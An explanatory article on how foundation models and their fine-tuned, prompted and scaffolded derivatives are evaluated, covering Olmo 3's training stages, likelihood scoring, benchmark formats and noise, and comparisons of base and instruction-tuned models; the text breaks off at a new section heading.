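# Evaluating Foundation Models and Their Fine-Tuned and Prompted Versions: What Each Test Reveals

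## What counts as a foundation model, and what counts as a derivative of it?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data so that people can later adapt it to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the best-known kind. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They rejected "general-purpose model" because they wanted a term for something unfinished that serves as a common basis for others to build on.

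Most people use a derivative of such a model rather than the unfinished model itself. A derivative is a version that someone has trained further, given a prompt, or surrounded with software. In *Foundation models in brief*, Schneider (2022) divides AI developers into providers, who make the foundation model, and adapters, who fit it to a use and may work for a different organisation. Adaptation has grown in importance. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training, the training that follows the original run.

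### From pretraining to a product

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a useful example because Ai2 published the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe how they built the models. The larger model has 32 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one).

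Pretraining sets the weights in the first place. Ai2 ran 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code through the model, adjusting the weights to make each actual next token more probable given the text before it. This took about 45 days, most of them on 1,024 GPUs, so only well-funded organisations do it at this scale.

After pretraining, Ai2 trains the model in two shorter stages before calling it a base model. The first, midtraining, uses a smaller set of data rich in mathematics, code and question answering. The second lets the model handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. Ai2 deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data, so even this "base" model has had some training on instructions. The model's scores also depend a good deal on the stage at which it is tested. On Ai2's group of mathematics tests, the 32B model scored 48.4 after pretraining,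 69.7 after midtraining and 61.4 after the long-context stage.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on inputs paired with desired outputs. Ai2 assembled about 2.25 million examples, most of them chains of reasoning and answers written by other models. SFT raises the probability of each token in the desired output, much as pretraining does, but on different data. It also teaches the model what form its responses should take. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on another model, lists instruction following, response formatting and correct use of the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the model's.

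Ai2 next did preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The better answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the worse ones from a Qwen 3 model about fifty times smaller. Ettinger and colleagues had found that more SFT on the larger model's answers made Olmo worse at this stage, but that pairing the same kind of answer with a bad one for DPO still improved it.

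The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (2024), an earlier Ai2 project, introduced the name. The model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and a program checks them against a known solution or a set of tests. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. Ai2 discarded groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed, because they don't indicate how to adjust the model. For open-ended chat, where no program can check the answers, another language model graded them.

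Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32B "Think" model, the variant that writes out its reasoning, after each of these stages:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | After longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
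| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

All four columns show derivatives of one base model, and none is best on every row. The longer RLVR run doubled DPO's score on IFBench but scored almost ten points lower on the chat test. Repeated runs of the chat test typically differ by little more than one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The extra training took 21 days on 224 GPUs and cost about $226,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 assumes, compared with $2.75 million for everything before it. The base model has no column because Ai2 tests its base models on a separate suite.

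Every step so far changes the weights, and here a single organisation carried out all of them. That is common, but in *Tülu 3*, Ai2 post-trained Llama 3.1, which Meta had pretrained. Some developers release base models expressly for others to adapt. In *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, Ai2 presents five small base models, compares them with 37 others, and invites researchers to adapt them on modest hardware.

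Outsiders who fine-tune a model often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Suppose a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA learns two thin matrices, U with 8 columns and V with 8 rows, and replaces W with W + UV. Together, U and V hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W. This saves a lot of memory, but it limits how the weights can change, because UV can have a rank of at most 8.

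A derivative can itself be the starting point for another model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the Olmo 3 Instruct model, the one for ordinary chat, starts from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base to reinforcement learning. Authors also use "base model" loosely. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses the term for two Qwen3 "Thinking" models that had already been through post-training, meaning only that its own training starts from them. The definition of Bommasani and colleagues permits this, because a chat model that someone can adapt further is still a foundation for the next version. A test report therefore needs to name the exact checkpoint, the saved set of weights. The original model is sometimes unavailable, as with Qwen 3 32B, which Ettinger and colleagues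 note has no released base model.

The remaining steps do not change the model's weights. Suppose a library builds a catalogue assistant on Olmo 3 Instruct. Its staff write a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation, which tells the model to answer briefly and only about books. They may also add few-shot examples, which are sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. Both change only the input, so anyone who can send text to the model can make such changes. A programmer also writes a scaffold, the software that passes the model's search requests to the catalogue, adds the results to the input and decides how much of the conversation to keep.

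Calling the result a different version of the model is useful in practice because changes to a product can affect its quality even when the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces weeks of complaints about its coding product to three such changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug in the scaffold kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies. Developers who reached the same models directly through the programming interface saw no change, so testing the model that way would have missed all three problems. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the new line, but a broader set of tests later included one on which it lowered performance by 3 percent. That figure comes from a single unnamed test, and the account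 is Anthropic's own, but the company had good reason to find any fault in its product, since it could easily fix the problem by reversing the changes.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Bommasani and colleagues divide evaluation the same way, into intrinsic evaluation of the foundation model itself, apart from any particular use, and extrinsic evaluation of an adapted version on a task. Extrinsic results therefore depend on both the model and the adaptation.

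One way to test a foundation model is on what pretraining trained it to do, which for a language model is predicting text, usually measured by perplexity. An evaluator takes a text that was not in the training data, looks up the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averages the negative logarithms and raises *e* to that average. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Because models cut text into tokens differently, evaluators often compare them using bits per byte, which is the negative log-likelihood of a text (with logarithms to base 2) divided by the text's length in bytes.

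Bommasani and colleagues see two weaknesses in judging foundation models by their performance on their training objectives. Models with incompatible objectives can't be compared on a common scale, and good prediction is only a proxy for the qualities people care about. They suggest measuring particular properties directly, such as whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, or adapting the model to a wide range of tasks and inferring its quality from the results as a whole.

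The second approach makes models hard to compare, a problem that affects nearly all benchmark results. A foundation model must be adapted before it can perform a task, and different models may be adapted in different ways. One may score higher because it is a stronger model or because its adaptation was better designed, and the score alone cannot separate these causes. Direct measurement does not fully avoid this problem either. Bommasani and colleagues concede in a footnote that it may still involve framing the property as a task.

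Their remedy is to report the resources used to adapt the model. Most evaluations already state how much data went into the adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues also want them to report the data used for *choosing* the adaptation. A person who tries forty prompts on a thousand labelled examples and keeps the best has used a thousand examples, even if that prompt contains none. They also want evaluations to report the access each method requires, because fine-tuning requires the ability to modify the weights, while prompting requires only the ability to send text. A comparison that ignores this may recommend a method that a customer of a closed model cannot use.

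The linguist Tal Linzen had argued that evaluations should track the resources used in pretraining, which could be said to matter more than those used in adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues agree in principle, but they doubt anyone can hold pretraining resources equal in practice because they differ so widely, for commercial reasons as much as scientific ones. Adaptation requires few enough resources for an evaluator to control them.

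### Writing a score as S(M, A, T)

Let S(M, A, T) be the score of model M, under adaptation A, on task T. A covers everything between the original weights and the answer: further training, the wording and layout of the prompt, few-shot examples, sampling settings and tools. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a Stanford comparison of 30 models, similarly specified each run on a model by its scenario, adaptation method and metric. In the notation used here, T includes the metric.

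Every test score depends on how the model was adapted to the test, including how it was prompted. HELM tested OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, using the same weights and questions in two prompt formats. When each possible answer went into a separate prompt, OPT scored 79.1 percent and ranked among the most accurate models. When all the answers appeared together after five solved examples, it scored 30.2 percent, close to guessing.

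Three quantities built from S(M, A, T) answer different questions:

- Performance under one fixed adaptation, S(M, A₀, T), where every model gets the same A₀. This may be a plain prompt, or the same course of fine-tuning for all, as in the method called train-before-test.
- The best performance within a stated budget B, which is the maximum of S(M, A, T) over all adaptations A that cost no more than B. The budget should cover data, computing, labour and access.
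- The performance of the version actually deployed, S(M, A_d, T), where A_d is whatever the product contains today, down to the last line of the system prompt.

Nobody can try every adaptation, so the best measured score is a lower bound on what is achievable within the budget. Automatic prompt optimization is one way to search for a higher score. Evaluators should also choose the best adaptation on separate data, since choosing it on the test itself inflates the score. The true maximum can't fall as the budget grows, but a deployed version's score has no such guarantee, as the Claude Code episode shows.

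An invented example makes the difference concrete. Two models, P and Q, take the same test, first as released and then after identical fine-tuning:

| Invented scores | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 80 |
| Model Q | 70 | 74 |

Q is better by ten points for someone who will use the model as it comes, and P is better by six for someone who can fine-tune it. Both scores are valid, but their average would not describe either person's situation. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* that it is nearly impossible to say which model is better without knowing the task. Here, knowing the task is not enough, because T is the same throughout and the answer still depends on A.

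The ranking can change again at deployment. Suppose a firm picks P, fine-tunes it to a score of 80, and then adds a system prompt that requires very short replies, which lowers the score to 72. A rival that fine-tuned Q to 74 and added no system prompt now has the better product, although P is still the better model to fine-tune.

When there are more than two models, two rankings can partly agree, and Kendall's tau measures how much. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (assuming no ties). Five models make ten pairs, so two rankings that disagree about a single pair have a tau of (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. P and Q make only one pair, which fine-tuning reverses, so the tau between the rankings before and after fine-tuning is −1.

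## How do you test a base model that does not follow instructions?

A base model continues text because pretraining teaches it only to predict what comes next. After the line "What is the capital of Norye?" it may write "Oslo", but it may also write "What is the capital of Sweden?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. It also doesn't reliably stop. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?* warns that base models "will continue and continue writing". Users therefore have to set a length limit and a stop sequence, a string that ends the output when it appears.

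Adding an instruction to the prompt can worsen a base model's response. *F-Eval* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in English and Chinese, gives an example of this. It therefore gives base models only a text to continue or a question to answer, and adds phrases such as "Please complete the text" only for chat models.

Evaluators have to turn each test into a text-prediction task. They can measure perplexity or bits per byte on held-out text, compare the probabilities the model assigns to several given answers, put solved examples before the question, or sample many answers and check them with a program.

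Testing how well a base model predicts held-out text is informative from the start of training. *EngGPT2* (2026) tracked perplexity, which falls as prediction improves, in English and Italian, alongside accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Perplexity fell steadily in both languages, while early MMLU scores stayed near the 25 percent expected from guessing. But perplexity averages over every token, so a model that predicts ordinary words well can score well despite knowing little about a subject. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) avoids this by cutting sentences from research papers just before a technical term and recording where the correct token ranks among all the tokens the model could produce next. For example, one prompt ends with "an Experience", and the missing word is "Replay", which completes the name of a reinforcement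 learning technique. Results on this automatic benchmark correlated at 0.99 with results on one that the researchers built by hand from a textbook.

### Scoring each answer by its likelihood

When a question comes with a fixed set of answers, the evaluator does not need the model to write anything. The evaluator appends each answer to the question in turn, runs the text through the model, and reads off the probability of each answer token given everything before it. Adding the logarithms gives the answer's total log-probability:

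log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(tokenⱼ | question, earlier answer tokens)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. If the score is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, it favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the sum. Suppose the question is "Why does the Moon shine?" and the options are "It burns gas" and "It reflects the light of the Sun", with one token per word. In this invented example, the model gives the three tokens of option 1 log-probabilities of −1, −4 and −1, for a total of −6. It gives the seven tokens of option 2 −1, −2, −1, −0.5, −1.5, −0.2 and −0.8, for a total of −7. Option 1 wins, although the model gave "reflects" a much higher probability than "burns" after "It".

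Evaluators correct for this in several ways:

| Score | Option 1: "It burns gas" | Option 2: "It reflects the light of the Sun" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −6 | −7 | Option 1 |
| Average per token | −6/3 = −2 | −7/7 = −1 | Option 2 |
| Average per character | −6/13 = −0.46 | −7/33 = −0.21 | Option 2 |
| Total minus the total without the question | −6 − (−8) = 2 | −7 − (−15) = 8 | Option 2 |

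The character counts include the space before each answer. The last row uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. Its calculation assumes that the two answers would score −8 and −15 after only the word "Answer:". PMI helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase that the model would rarely write unprompted. Averaging has its own bias, because easily predicted words, such as "the" after "of", raise a long answer's average score.

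*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a testing standard from Ai2, compared these corrections on 15 base models and ten tests. Averaging per character gave the best score for all 15 models on HellaSwag, and PMI did so on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The standard uses no correction on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test. Averaging per character gave some models slightly higher scores there, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

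Likelihood scoring only compares the model's probabilities for the listed answers. In the Moon example, the model would write option 1 about 0.25 percent of the time and option 2 about 0.09 percent, so it would nearly always write something else. The evaluator must also decide how to turn the scores into a result. Accuracy on a question stays at zero until the right answer scores higher than the others, whereas the probability of the right answer can rise gradually throughout training.

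### Cloze and lettered questions

The Moon question is in cloze form, so the model never sees the options side by side, and the evaluator scores the full text of each. In the lettered form, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. This removes the problem of length and makes an option like "none of the above" meaningful. However, the model has to connect each option's content to an arbitrary letter, which models learn to do only after a good deal of pretraining.

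Gu and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU throughout its training. The model scored at chance in lettered form until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. Later the cloze score levelled off and the lettered score passed it. Weak and strong models split in a similar way on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The eight weakest models scored near chance in lettered form but above chance in cloze form. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 percent in lettered form and 69.0 percent in cloze form.

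Comparing published scores is risky if they do not state the format. Meta reported 78.6 percent for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, while a public leaderboard reported 60.2. Both used 25 solved examples, but Meta used letters and the leaderboard used the cloze form. Gu and colleagues recommend running both and keeping the better score, which means choosing the better of two adaptations for each model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) follows this rule for most tests but runs MMLU only with letters to save compute. Its 1-billion-parameter comparison model scored 26.9 percent on MMLU after training on 4 trillion tokens, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the test is almost useless for evaluating models of that size.

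Scores on lettered questions also depend on details unrelated to knowledge. Sharma and colleagues changed the ranking of models on MMLU just by reordering the options. A lettered score therefore reflects both knowledge and practice at the format, so researchers have rewritten ARC and HellaSwag as lettered questions to separate the two.

Few-shot prompts help with either form. If the test question comes after five others, each followed by "Answer:" and a correct answer, the most likely continuation is another answer in the same style. Gu and colleagues chose their five examples by hand and balanced the correct letters, to avoid prompts in which, say, four of the five answers are A.

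None of this works well for programs or mathematical solutions, where many different texts are correct. Evaluators instead sample answers and check each one by running the code or comparing the final number with the correct answer. They often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

### What makes a benchmark useful during pretraining

Developers test unfinished and very small models to make decisions about large ones. To choose between two sets of training data, they may train a small model on each, then train the large model on the set that gave the better scores. This works only if the small models score above chance, their scores are fairly stable between checkpoints, and the ranking of the two sets holds at larger scale.

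Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, call the last property decision accuracy. It is the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. With no ties, Kendall's tau is twice this share minus 1. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. If models score between 40 and 60 with a mean of 50, the signal is 0.4. If a typical model's score has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

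They tested this on models trained on 25 different datasets, using models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. They then replaced each test's usual score with the bits per byte of the correct answer. The decision accuracies below are for models of 150 million parameters predicting the 1-billion ranking:

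| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

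Choosing data by a small model's usual mathematics scores was about as good as tossing a coin. Such a model solves almost no problems, but the probability it assigns to a correct written solution still depends on what it has learned. PIQA is an exception, because its ratio doubled but decisions based on it did not improve. The "large" models here are very small by current standards, so the results support predictions across a modest range of sizes but do not show whether those predictions extend to frontier models.

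Adding more questions does not always make a test more reliable. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the whole exam and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5 percent of questions contain errors were also among the 20 with the worst ratios.

Averaging scores over several checkpoints is an easy way to reduce noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether training first on artificial bracket sequences helps a model learn grammar. In one comparison, the method raised the score by 2.93 points at a single checkpoint but lowered it by an average of 0.28 points over six checkpoints.

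The format and scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models, identical except for their training data, under two reasonable-looking setups. Among other differences, one setup used the cloze form and measured accuracy, while the other used answer letters and measured the probability of the right answer. The two rankings were negatively correlated (tau = −0.6), and the dataset that came first under one setup came last under the other.

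Qian and colleagues judged setups by whether scores rise during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. Across 26 models of 2 billion parameters, the probability of the right answer did better than other metrics in 93 percent of its comparisons, and accuracy did better in 6 percent. On three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, those figures were 63 and 37 percent, and the lettered form also became more competitive. Three models is a small sample, but the change is in the same direction as Gu and colleagues found. Qian and colleagues admit that there is no ground truth for the best setup, and a test could meet all three of their criteria while measuring something narrow.

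Good tests are scarcer outside English. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese models, checked the existing Portuguese tests on successive checkpoints of another model and found that only three gave a reasonably steady signal. It defines the signal-to-noise ratio as a test's mean score divided by its standard deviation. Unlike Heineman and colleagues' ratio of the same name, this would be high for a test on which every model scores the same, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.

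### The Olmo 3 base suite

OlmoBaseEval, the suite that Ai2 published with Olmo 3, applies most of these ideas. It has 43 tasks, about four times as many as Ai2 used for Olmo 2. Ettinger and colleagues collected 23,000 scores from 70 open-weight models and grouped tests that ranked the models similarly, then moved a few by hand so that each group had one format. The six groups are science multiple choice, other multiple choice, question answering, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. Format strongly affected the grouping. Tests where the model writes a short answer ranked models much as cloze tests did, and differently from tests where the model picks a lettered option.

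The "Easy" part of the suite is for small experiments. It measures bits per byte on correct answers, human-written mathematical solutions and working programs, and it gives a usable signal even for models of 190 million parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens is still too weak to show improvement on the "Main" part. Ettinger and colleagues checked that the two parts tend to rank models similarly, then used the Easy part to choose the mixture of pretraining data. They trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, used the results to predict how any other mixture would score, and searched for the best one.

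The Main part is for the full pretraining run and midtraining. It uses multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, cloze questions, short written answers, and sampled solutions and programs. For several code tests, Ai2 draws 32 samples per problem and reports pass@1 and pass@16. To find tests that were too noisy, the team evaluated the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model. They removed BoolQ because models tended to switch between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no". They left CruxEval, which asks what a piece of code will output, out of the code average because its noise would have dominated the average.

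Ai2 also wrote new tests to address problems it had found in testing base models. Basic Skills tests simple arithmetic, logic and coding with questions that a model can answer by continuing the text. Gen2MC converts five short-answer tests to multiple choice, because their lists of accepted answers were incomplete and some correct answers were marked wrong. On CoQA, a test about conversations, the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 when it had to write the answer and 95.8 when it chose a letter, while Olmo 3 32B scored 74.1 and 96.4. Gemma could evidently identify the answers, so its low written score probably reflects how it phrased them or where it stopped.

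Ai2 left four tests unused until release to check whether it had tuned its model to the others. Their results sometimes differ from those of the main suite. Olmo 3 7B beats Gaperon 8B, another fully open model, by 38 points on the main group of mathematics tests, but trails it by 10 on the held-out DeepMind Math. Ai2's midtraining data included new problems modelled on those in MATH, one of the main tests, which may explain part of the reversal. Differences in Gaperon's training data could also explain it.

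Ettinger and colleagues tried chat tests on base models during midtraining to estimate how the models might do after post-training. They wrapped each request in a plain "Question: … Answer:" template, added stop sequences, and left out tests that need a paid model as judge. Most disagreements between these results and the main base suite were noise, so they relied on the base suite for decisions. They give no figures for this, but the reasoning is sound, because a chat test adds the template and the stopping rule as sources of error on a model that has yet to learn either. To get some measure of real user requests, they also calculated perplexity on chat conversations after masking the tokens that mostly reflect chat style. They found these tokens by fine-tuning a small model on a little chat data and looking for those whose probability rose most.

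*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same suite to compare a newer Ai2 model with nine others.

### What base tests leave out

Tests of a base model cannot show how helpful its chat version will be. Helpfulness depends on working out what a user wants, choosing a suitable length and stopping at the right point, and post-training shapes all of these. Of the tests Ai2 left out for base models, AlpacaEval comes closest to measuring helpfulness.

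Base-model tests also can't show whether the chat version will refuse harmful requests. OlmoBaseEval contains no test of such requests, and a likelihood score would not be enough to predict refusals anyway. A high probability for a dangerous answer suggests that the base model has the knowledge, but post-training can teach the chat version to withhold it.

The tests also don't cover long agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps and recovers from its mistakes. The Main suite allows at most 1,280 tokens per answer. Ai2 tests long inputs separately, but finding a fact in a long document is a different skill from completing a long task.

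### Who can run these tests

Anyone with enough hardware can run all of these tests on an open-weight base model, but outsiders testing a closed model can run only those that the company's interface supports. Likelihood scoring requires the probabilities a model assigns to text supplied by the evaluator. Sun and colleagues could not use it on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they asked those models to write down their choice. GPT-4 scored 78 percent on their benchmark and no open model scored above 55 percent, but this comparison is between a chat model and base models, partly under different scoring methods.

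OpenAI sold access to base models for years. Its product page for one of them, *davinci-002*, describes them as "not trained with instruction following". They replaced the original GPT-3 models, so outsiders could learn little from testing them about the base of GPT-4 or later models. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it had no plans to release new models through the interface these models used. Its *Deprecations* page lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and the smaller babbage-002.

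The leading closed models are not available as base models, so only their developers, and anyone those developers admit, can test them before post-training. Other researchers have to study open-weight base models instead. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, a commentary on the open-weight market, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the closed frontier in June 2026. Developers may not keep releasing weights, however. Meta, whose Llama base models appear in many of the comparisons above, released Muse Spark without weights in April 2026.

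## How do a base model and its instruction-tuned version compare on the same tests?

The most direct way to measure the effect of post-training is to give the same test to a base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it. The two share their size and pretraining, so the models differ only in post-training. But the evaluator must also choose a prompt and a way to get answers from each model, and some studies use different ones for the two models.

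In the comparisons below, tuning usually makes a single answer more likely to be correct and in the form the user asked for. It also usually makes the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether it is right, and makes repeated answers more alike. Which version scores higher therefore depends partly on which of these properties the test measures.

### Mathematics with one attempt or many

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tested the versions of Olmo 3 7B with identical sampling settings. On GSM8K, the base model's single most likely answer was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. With 16 sampled answers per problem, this gap mostly closed, and every version got at least one correct answer on 94 to 97 percent of the problems.

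In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 answers was correct. With no solved examples in the prompt, seven of the eight base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K. Llama 3 70B scored 90.8 percent as a base model and 58.2 percent after tuning, and Kimi K2 scored 98.9 percent and 67.6 percent.

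However, Munjal and colleagues generated the 20 attempts differently for the two groups. For the base models, they started each answer with a different one of the most likely first tokens, then continued with the most probable token at every step. For the tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random sampling is, and values near zero almost always select the most likely token. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, sampling at 0.05 picks the second about once in 3,300 draws. The tuned models were therefore making almost the same attempt 20 times, which could skew the comparison. With the Olmo figures, comparing 16 attempts by the base model with one by Instruct would put the base model about 15 points ahead, although Instruct is much more reliable.

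Decoding can't be the whole explanation, because tuned Kimi K2 rose to 95.8 percent when Munjal and colleagues added eight solved examples to the prompt and kept the decoding settings the same. The answer format is another likely cause. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, while a small language model extracted the answers from the base models' free text. Without examples, tuned Qwen3 0.6B scored 84.8 percent, well above tuned Kimi K2, which is more than a thousand times larger. Mathematical ability probably doesn't explain that ordering. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling to later work, so their zero-shot result does not show that the base models reason better.

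With the eight examples, the base model led in four pairs and the tuned model led in the other four. The largest lead for a tuned model was 7.4 points, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The base versions of Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 stayed ahead by 1.3 to 3.9 points. The base models still had the advantage of more varied attempts.

The choice of grader also affected the results. On Math-500, a set of harder problems with answers in mathematical notation, base Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than its tuned version under one automatic grader and 0.8 points higher under another. Kimi K2's tuned version scored 0.4 points higher than its base model under the first grader and 0.4 points lower under the second. Tuning helped some small models far more. The 3-billion-parameter Llama rose from 29.0 to 67.2 percent under the first grader and from 33.6 to 64.2 percent under the second.

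Munjal and colleagues also found base models ahead in six of eight pairs on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, when the prompt had no examples. This result deserves less weight because their tables give two different 3-billion-parameter base models identical scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error. They also argue that tuning makes models brittle, because tuned Kimi K2 fell from 94.2 percent on Math-500 to 76.3 percent on problems altered so that memorised solutions fail. But they report no base scores on the altered problems, so tuning may not have caused the drop.

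### The alignment tax in knowledge and grammar

Researchers call the ability that a model loses in post-training the "alignment tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general set of tests minus its score after safety training, so a positive number is a loss. In the notation introduced earlier, this is the difference between S(M, A, T) for two adaptations, a plain prompt and post-training. A poor prompt for the base model can therefore hide a loss, and an awkward format for the tuned model can make one appear where there is none.

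How much alignment lowers a model's scores varies by ability and by model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested an adapter trained on a reward for good behaviour, applying it at different strengths. As the strength rose from 0 to 2, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 82.2 to 65.5 on GSM8K but only from 71.4 to 69.3 on MMLU. Its score rose by almost five points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B gained nearly seven points on TruthfulQA and lost only about two on GSM8K.

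Grammar tests can avoid prompts and sampling altogether. Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues (2025), in *UrBLiMP*, collected 5,696 pairs of Urdu sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, much like "the cat sleeps" and "the cat sleep". A model gets a pair right if it assigns lower perplexity to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50 percent. The base versions of Gemma 3 did better at every size:

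| Gemma 3 size | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| 4B | 88.1% | 78.9% |
| 12B | 92.7% | 85.9% |
| 27B | 92.4% | 86.8% |

Adeeba and colleagues report that the differences at 1B, 4B and 12B are statistically significant. Accuracy fell much more than average on some constructions. In Urdu, for example, the subject of a sentence like "I liked this blog post" takes a form meaning "to me". The 27B model's accuracy on such sentences fell from 84.2 to 56.1 percent.

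These scores show that tuning changed the probabilities Gemma assigns to bare Urdu sentences, but not that the tuned models write worse Urdu when answering questions. Post-training prepares a model for conversations, and the test contains none. Some tuning is also compatible with a high score. Alif, an instruction-tuned Llama model with extra pretraining on Urdu, scored 93.3 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for the base model Llama 3 8B.

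Sharma and colleagues found a similar but less even loss when they tested how well models predict technical terms in research papers. In six pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters, the base versions generally did better. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did worse after tuning in all four fields, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B lost less and sometimes improved. Sharma and colleagues compared the rank of the correct term rather than its probability, because tuning tends to concentrate probability on the first choice. For example, the correct term could stay in second place even as tuning cut its probability from 30 to 2 percent and raised the first choice's from 50 to 95.

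Tuned models instead score higher on a benchmark of population statistics. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested how accurately models estimate the share of people in the United States with various traits. One question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. If the model gives the letter for "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the letter for "no" 0.03, its estimate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25 percent. Plečko and colleagues averaged over different orders of the options and compared the result with survey data. A score of 0 means the model did no better than a trivial guess, and 100 means its estimates are statistically indistinguishable from the data.

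The study compared base and tuned models from five families on 94 tasks, each of which describes people by two to five characteristics. It could not include Phi-4 because its base model is unreleased. The tuned version equalled or beat the base in every family, although tuning lowered some individual scores for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. But all the scores were poor. On a subset of these tasks, a guesser who knew each trait's overall rate but not how it varies between groups would score 46. The best open model scored 17 or 33 on the full set, depending on the form of the question. Differences among such low scores are weak evidence of differences in knowledge, and the tuned models may just be better at answering with letters.

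### Where a tuned model's abilities come from

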